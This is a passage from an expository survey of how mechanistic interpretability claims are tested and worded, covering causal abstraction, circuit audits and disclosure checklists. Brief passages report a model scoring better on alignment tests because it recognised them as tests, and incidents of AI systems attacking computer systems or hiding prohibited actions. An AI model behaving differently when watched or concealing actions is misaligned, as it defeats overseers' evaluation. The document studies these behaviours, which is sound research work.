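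A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so the analyst needs an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The analyst swaps a few of these coordinates, then uses the inverse map to convert the result back into activations. DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

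Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this freedom makes the test trivial. They prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
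- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitable layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

To see why, take the base A, A, B, C and the source A, B, C, C again. Because every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and look up whether its first pair matches. It puts that fact in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. Swapping in the source's value for that coordinate combines "the first pair doesn't match" with "the input was A, A, B, C", which no real input does. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation that makes the network answer "yes". The patch then succeeds because the map supplies the right answer, whether or not the network compared the first two items.

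The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't apply to untrained networks, but Sutter and colleagues also tested these in experiments. They used reversible neural networks as maps and measured accuracy on held-out examples. On the task with two pairs, the most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent in networks with random weights. On IOI, they tested an algorithm that stores only the order of the names, such as "A and B ... B gave to". Accuracy was 100 per cent in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even when fully trained.

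In practice, the maps did not fit every algorithm. For the algorithm that stores the first item, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map, which is about chance on a yes-or-no task. The researchers think the maps were not powerful enough, since the network's activations do seem to identify the first item. A perfect map can therefore exist but be hard to train. But success on held-out examples is not enough to show that a trained map has found the network's own mechanism.

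### Encoding assumptions as part of the claim

A claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it also states which encodings of the variables count. If every encoding counted, almost any network would store the order of the names, but the claim that GPT-2 stores it along one direction could turn out to be false.

Restricting the maps to rotations makes failure possible again. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly both before and throughout training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. So reporting how complex a map has to be to match the algorithm, for both the trained and the untrained model, is more informative than reporting the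 accuracy of one map.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They point out that researchers had the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never resolved it. One proposal was to count the length of the probe's own description. Doing the same for alignment maps would penalise a map that did the calculation itself, so description length could help here too, though the result would again depend on the language chosen.

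Rotations may also exclude real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Its authors knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, so linear maps are a reasonable first choice for such models, though they are not guaranteed to work.

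Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the analyst is looking for. In one task, a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this but failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

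A perfect match also doesn't show where a variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without each variable having its own separate part of the network. A claim about a circuit names particular parts, so it also requires each variable to correspond to its own part.

This does not make mechanisms arbitrary, because once the analyst has fixed the level, the encoding and the interventions, the network's behaviour determines whether the description passes the test. People who believe in a privileged division would reply that some levels and encodings must still be better than others, and that causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer the better ones.

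### What all the surviving explanations share

A more cautious position is that evidence only narrows the explanations down to an equivalence class, and that researchers should claim only what is true of every member. Elhage and colleagues set a good precedent by describing the attention head with matrix products that stay the same when its internal coordinates change. The same approach works for whole networks in one respect, since *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that an abstraction of a network carries over to any reversible rewriting of it.

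Some parts may be interchangeable, as in the Pythia study, so what the circuits share can't always be given as a list of parts. If one search returns {P, Q1, R} and another returns {P, Q2, R}, both circuits fit the claim that the task needs P, R and at least one of Q1 and Q2.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares circuits without requiring a list of shared parts. It compresses each circuit into a chain with one representation per layer, and a linear map must be able to identify the circuit's output from each representation. According to the paper, the map from a circuit to its compressed form is not unique either.

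The main objection is that the shared content may explain little. The two algorithms that fitted the tiny XOR network each compute two intermediate values from A and B and then combine them, but that description leaves out most of what made either algorithm an explanation.

When explanations fit the evidence equally well, it also matters why. No experiment can distinguish two descriptions that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream, and neither is missing anything. But the two formulas for heads A and B agreed whenever researchers patched one head at a time and differed once researchers set both, so an analyst who assumed they could never be distinguished would have stopped before running the experiment that did so.

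### Usefulness as the test

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends instead choosing a proxy task, which is a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. An explanation is then judged by whether it helps with the task.

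Their main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. On these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a complete circuit for how the model recognises tests. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple change worked better than more complex methods.

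The team also cites its experience with SAEs, which it spent much of 2024 trying to improve. Reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be for an SAE to count as a good account of the model. Results on proxy tasks were clearer. The team had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

A description can pass this kind of test without matching the model's own variables. Suppose a network handles colour and shape separately, but a researcher describes it with nine features, one for each coloured shape. If the model behaves the same way on all blue squares, and likewise for the other coloured shapes, the features divide the pictures into nine groups, and testing a few from each could replace testing them all. But the nine features could fail on a new combination, such as a yellow square, where separate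 features for colour and shape would be more likely to help.

Claiming that a mechanism is useful still requires some of the same checks as claiming that it is the true one. The Sonnet result is convincing only if subtracting unrelated directions of the same size doesn't also raise the rate of misaligned behaviour, since pushing a model into an unusual state could be enough to cause it.

Critics worry more about what the approach leads researchers to ignore. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that people could rarely have predicted the value of the most important discoveries, and imagined asking Newton or Darwin to justify their work by its expected impact. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, the field will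 keep whichever methods improve the metric, even if others would have taught researchers more about the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' thinking at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide prohibited actions. These are reasons for urgency, but they don't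 show that a full decomposition is impossible. Nanda and colleagues also say that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and that others should not necessarily stop.

### The case for full reverse engineering

The argument for continuing is that a partial explanation may fail when it matters. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* describes the goal as a complete account of a model's algorithm that would let researchers predict the model's behaviour in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. A direction that exposes misbehaviour in today's tests might not expose it in situations that nobody has tested.

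Both sides can cite recent results. Cammarata thinks the outlook for reverse engineering is much better than he had feared, since most neurons may already be readable. The weight-sparse models from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI offer another route to it. But neither approach has yet produced a complete account of a large model, and the pragmatic researchers are deciding what to do in the meantime.

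### Where the choice of view changes the research

Suppose two IOI circuits both pick the right name every time but share few edges, like those that Chen and colleagues found. Researchers with different views would probably do different things next:

| View | Likely next step |
|---|---|
| There is a privileged division | Search for ablations that break each circuit, and prefer the simpler one that survives |
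| Mechanisms depend on the level | Use interchange interventions to test whether both circuits carry out the same algorithm |
| Evidence fixes an equivalence class | State what both circuits require, and look for an experiment on which they disagree |
| Usefulness is the test | Keep whichever circuit better predicts or controls the model on a chosen task |

The views also lead researchers to stop at different points. Someone looking for a privileged division will keep working on a decomposition that leaves part of the model unexplained. A pragmatic researcher may stop once a single direction is enough for their purpose, and may never look for the circuit behind it.

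The choice of view matters much less for a narrow claim, such as the claim that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name. Researchers with any of these views would test it by changing that signal in the original model, predicting how the answer should shift, and checking the prediction on new prompts. They would also distrust a method that found the same signal in an untrained model.

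## Wording the claim

The same circuit experiment can support a modest claim or seem to support a sweeping one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) illustrates this with a disease mechanism proposed by an AI system. A paper could call the mechanism a testable candidate, a candidate with support in certain cell lines, or a validated therapy. These descriptions of the same hypothesis require very different evidence.

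For circuits, the main claims run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This intervention changes the output | The score with and without the intervention on stated prompts, and a control intervention of similar size |
| These units suffice under this ablation | The circuit's score with everything else replaced, beside the scores of the full and the fully ablated model |
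| This unit plays this role | Interventions whose results the role predicts in advance, and control tasks that should not be affected |
| This is how the model does the task | Evidence for each role and each connection in the intact model, on new prompts, and tests against rival accounts |
| This is the only circuit | A proof or complete search that rules out every other circuit of a stated kind |

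A claim further down the table doesn't always imply the ones above it. For example, a head's role may be well tested even though the circuit it belongs to is far from sufficient. A sufficient circuit may also work by a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

Naming units often leads researchers to move from the second claim to the third without noticing. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide, points out that "head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit" and "head 9.9 is a name mover" need different evidence. Patching can support the first statement, but "name mover" also describes what the head does. Wang and colleagues supported that description with the copying test on the head's weights and by finding that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). Barez and colleagues also call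 for tests on control behaviours to show that a role is specific.

The last claim in the table is rarely worth making. Even in the XOR network, which was small enough to search completely, the search found 85 perfect circuits.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung, association, covers claims that two things occur together. The second, intervention, covers claims that changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, covers claims that the outcome in one particular case would have been different. Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung.

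Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this.

| Rung | Experiment | Supported claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict from a layer's activations whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace those activations and measure the refusal rate | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and the change will stop new jailbreaks |
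| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, find a change that would have made the model refuse | The change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Counterfactuals are hard to establish in medicine because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. In a network, testing one specified change on one prompt is easy because a researcher can run the prompt twice and change only one activation between runs. Broader claims that Joshi and colleagues also class as counterfactual, such as the claim that a circuit is unique, are harder to establish because they depend on alternatives that nobody has tried.

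Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. Here it could be the change in refusal rate when a certain direction is added after layer 12. The intervention class is the set of changes under consideration, such as adding any multiple of that direction. The equivalence class contains the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, the direction might encode the decision to refuse, or the judgement that a request is harmful, which later layers turn into a refusal. Adding it would raise the refusal rate in either case. A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by adding the direction and asking the model whether a harmless request is harmful.

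A new kind of experiment can therefore shrink the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to distinguish two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. How small the class needs to be depends on the purpose. Steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing one fact requires separating it from related facts.

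### How often the wording goes too far

To see how common the problem is, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026, and to rate the rung of each claim's method and the rung of its wording. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. In the wording, "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

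Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded on a higher rung than the method. The average was 64 per cent in papers on circuit discovery. Most of these claims were one rung too high, typically because a paper used mechanistic language to describe patching results. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

The exact share of claims that are too strong is uncertain. It falls to 47 per cent if one excuses the 12 claims that were too strong only because they used "the" or a conventional verb. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt. They judged between 34.4 and 65.6 per cent of the claims too strong, with Opus 4.5 giving 41.9 per cent this time. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 on the method's rung, above the target of 0.6 set in advance, and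 0.56 on the wording's rung, below it. People checked the facts for 43 of the claims, but no panel of human experts rated the whole set.

The audit's rules were also strict. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a paper that used "the circuit" got no credit for saying later that other circuits might exist. Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in their rating guide and as a claim of association in their checklist for authors. They say that the audit measures how readers could misunderstand the wording and is not evidence against the findings themselves.

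### Validation is not identification

A claim can also go too far when researchers offer a good score in place of an argument. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Position*, sum up the problem as "validation is not identification". A validation score measures what happened when researchers intervened, but identifying a mechanism also requires explaining why that result points to the proposed mechanism and not to another. This explanation always rests on assumptions, and Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list them, as economists commonly do.

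In an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. One person coded the papers, and the sample was small and hand-picked, so these figures are not an estimate of how common the practice is.

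In a second audit, two human coders coded 30 papers. Neither found a section on assumptions in any paper, and they judged that a score had replaced an argument in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how one resolves their disagreements. Their agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (0 at chance, like alpha) of 0.43 on whether a score had replaced an argument and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. More seriously, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could not have seen a section in the body of a paper, so finding none adds little to the result from the first ten.

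The recommendation doesn't depend on these numbers. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is wrong, or state what finding would count against it.
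5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

For activation patching, they name three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal route, patching does not switch on other routes, and the score captures the behaviour. Applied to the IOI circuit, a disclosure section might contain this table:

| Assumption | Evidence | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads include every route | Against: some removals left the circuit and the full model 3.09 logits apart | The heads account for part of the behaviour |
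| Patching a head does not switch on another route | Against: backup heads took over when the name movers were gone | The drop in score shows what the model loses after compensation, not what the head normally contributes |
| The logit difference captures the behaviour | Mixed: it measures the choice between two names but not the decision to output a name | The claim covers only the choice between the names |

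Most of this evidence comes from the original study, so Lin and Liu are unfair to say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes. But readers have to work out the table's last column themselves, and the wording of the result depends on it.

### Recording the experiment and its alternatives

Kadu and colleagues, who tested whether one head's effect carries over when another head changes, end with a checklist for patching studies. It has six recommendations:

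- Fix the set of candidate mechanisms, and the coordinates used to describe each site, before looking at how patching changes the output.
- Save the internal states that the patches produce as well as the outputs.
- Use the same range of replacement values when comparing two kinds of intervention.
- Check a fitted model's predictions on new interventions before trusting its error bars.
- Before reusing a head's effect elsewhere, run the four-point contrast, and report how large the numerical noise is.
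- Allow for repeated use of the same prompts and replacement activations when calculating uncertainty.

The advice about ranges came from an easy mistake. Their single-site patches went beyond the values that heads produced, while their joint patches did not. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching then seemed to give weaker evidence than single-site patching about some possible interaction. With matched ranges, this happened in only 9 runs.

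Researchers also need to report the settings they tried and abandoned. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, shows how much a claim about a circuit can depend on the choice of settings. He tried 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and used a fixed rule to describe each circuit's size and location. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 41.1 per cent produced one described as large and mostly in early layers. The next most common description, at 28.5 per cent, was small and mostly in late layers.

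Some of this disagreement comes from circuits too poor to publish. About a third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits picked the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. A fairer comparison ignores size in the statement and includes only circuits with the same number of edges. Two such circuits still disagreed about the layers 27 per cent of the time. The study covers only one model and one task.

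Mahale writes about the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. He proposes that anyone filing a claim about a circuit should list the settings a competent analyst could defend, fix in advance the rule for turning a circuit into a claim, and report what share of the settings support the claim. A regulator who tolerates 20 per cent disagreement would accept a claim only if at least 80 per cent of the settings supported it. The filer should also report how many settings gave no circuit. In his study, more than half gave none.

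In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues called for shared guidelines that would develop over time, partly because of the dispute over group multiplication, which a third team had to resolve. They proposed a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticism, where researchers could turn lessons into guidelines and trace the evidence behind each claim. Their draft steps for auditing a patching study include checking the prompts, measuring the clean and corrupted runs, reproducing some results, and repeating the analysis with other scores.

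They illustrate the last step with an imaginary hospital model that labels patients' symptom descriptions as urgent or not. A study finds that patching certain parts raises the probability of "urgent". Suppose "urgent" and "not urgent" both have a logit of 1, and an irrelevant third word has a logit of 2. If patching lowers the third word's logit to 0, the probability of "urgent" doubles from 0.21 to 0.42, but "urgent" is still no more likely than "not urgent". An auditor who recalculated the result as a logit difference would find no effect.

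Lan and colleagues also had a language model check a written account of an IOI circuit against ten criteria. The account met eight but lacked results from multiple random seeds and from different ways of breaking ties during pruning. This kind of check can find omissions in a report, but it doesn't verify the evidence presented.

### A combined checklist

These proposals overlap, and for a circuit study they reduce to seven entries. The examples describe the original IOI study.

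| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The parts searched, how they were obtained, and the parts left running | 144 attention heads, with all MLP blocks left running |
| Site | The exact activation, edge or weight changed, at which tokens, and what was held fixed | A head's whole output at each token position |
| Replacement | The value put in, the prompts it came from, and whether the test was noising or denoising | The average over prompts with three unrelated names and the same template |
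| Score | The formula, any cut-off, and the scores of the full and fully ablated models | Mean logit difference, 3.56 in the full model |
| Data | The model, the prompts, any filtering, and which results come from new prompts | GPT-2 small, 15 templates with random names |
| Alternatives tried | Other settings and circuits, including failures, and which choices came before the results | A 13-head circuit that came closer to the full model's score |
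| What stays undistinguished | Explanations that fit equally well, and an experiment that could separate them | Other sets of heads that would pass the same test |

A claim needs to give the formula for its score because the score's name can be ambiguous. Hanna and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a ratio, where a perfect match scores 1, while Bayat Makou and colleagues use it for a KL divergence, where a perfect match scores 0.

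The faithfulness cut-off can matter as much as the formula. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The standard model needed fewer edges than the other at 70 per cent faithfulness (512 against 1,000) but more at 95 per cent (16,000 against 2,000). Reporting only one cut-off could therefore make either model's circuit look simpler.

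A similar problem arises when a claim covers only some of the data. Mechanistic Validity cites head 10.7, a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. An earlier study called copy suppression the head's "main role" based on a figure of 76.9 per cent, measured on selected text. The guide recommends giving the figure, naming the text, and saying the rest is unexplained.

### Three sentences rewritten

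Mechanistic Validity quotes a typical claim about the indirect object circuit: "the model computes indirect object identification through a circuit of 26 heads". A more accurate version would be:

> In GPT-2 small, we found 26 attention heads that preserve 87 per cent of the mean logit difference between the two names on sentences from 15 templates. We left the MLP blocks running and set all other heads to their average outputs on prompts with three unrelated names. A circuit of 13 heads came closer to the full model's score, so this is not the only set of heads that passes the test.

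- "The model" becomes "GPT-2 small", the only model in the study.
- "Computes ... through" suggests that the heads do the whole task and that their procedure is known. The new version reports what the test measured, which is sufficiency under one ablation.
- The MLP blocks appear because the result depends on them.
- "Indirect object identification" becomes a set of template sentences, because English has many other sentences with indirect objects.
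- The last sentence stops readers from taking "a circuit" to mean "the circuit".

The account of what each head does can follow in a separate sentence, with its own evidence.

The next example is an overstated summary of the feature circuit that Marks and colleagues drew for subject-verb agreement: "Pythia-70M chooses a verb by detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and waiting for the relative clause to end." A better version is:

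> For one type of sentence with a relative clause, we found a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M. It includes sparse autoencoder features that are active on singular or plural subjects, and others that are active where a relative clause ends. With all other nodes set to their averages, the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. We therefore suggest that these features are part of how the model chooses the verb.

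- "Chooses a verb by" becomes a suggestion, because the circuit lost most of the model's preference for the right verb.
- "Detecting" and "waiting" become "active on" and "active where". The descriptions of the features come from the text that activates them, which is evidence of association. To restore the stronger verbs, a researcher could switch the feature for a singular subject to a plural one and check that the verb changes as predicted.
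- The new version names the sparse autoencoder because another dictionary might divide the same activations differently.
- It also limits the claim to one type of sentence.

For a safety-relevant behaviour, consider "We found the model's deception feature, so we can now detect when it lies." This resembles an example of strong wording in Joshi and colleagues' rating guide. With invented figures, the careful version might be:

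> In role-play prompts, one sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88 per cent of the answers that human raters labelled deceptive and 9 per cent of those they labelled honest. Turning it off lowered the share of deceptive answers from 40 to 28 per cent. Turning off other, equally active features lowered it to 38 per cent on average. We have not tested the feature outside role play or on a model that is trying to avoid detection.

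- "The model's deception feature" becomes "one feature", since others may respond to deception too.
- "Deception" becomes the raters' label. Joshi and colleagues warn that a label depends on the examples compared. If the honest answers were also more formal, the feature might be tracking formality.
- "Detect" becomes two rates, because a single success rate can mislead. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the feature would flag about 90 honest answers for every deceptive one.
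- The result of turning the feature off is new. It is evidence that the feature affects deceptive answers, and the comparison with other features shows that most of the drop is not just a result of disturbing the model.
- The last sentence names the situations in which someone would most want to rely on the detector.

### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

Most entries in the checklist record facts that the researcher already knows, so the added burden should be small. Lin and Liu's fourth requirement does not always call for a new experiment, since the researcher may instead state what finding would count against an assumption. Lin and Liu also exempt papers that make no causal claims.

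Trying alternatives can be expensive. Mahale's study ran 1,320 circuit searches, more than many researchers working on large models could manage. A researcher who ran only one search can still disclose that they tried no other settings, so readers can give the result less weight. Checking the wording costs much less. All the repeat ratings in the audit by Joshi and colleagues cost about $139.

A more serious worry is that authors will paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Readers learn very little from "Other circuits may exist", which is true of nearly every study. "We did not test whether backup heads replace the ones we removed" is more useful because it identifies an experiment that could change the conclusion.

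Some researchers may also think the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines can start small and change as researchers learn more, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last even as particular techniques are replaced. The case for disclosing assumptions is stronger than the case for standardising methods, because an experiment relies on its assumptions whether or not researchers agree on the best way to run it.

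Joshi and colleagues accept that a method can work without a guarantee about mechanisms, which is the remaining objection to requiring one. Researchers have used directions in activation space to make models refuse, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. But success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers that stop working on new kinds of data. A successful test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere.

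The objection holds for narrow claims. If a filter based on a model's activations blocks most harmful requests in the traffic it handles, that record is enough to show that it works on that traffic. Developers who knew the mechanism would still need such testing, because the model may not use even a well-identified feature. But a developer who says the filter will also stop new kinds of attack needs either tests on such attacks or a reason to expect the filter to respond to them in the same way.
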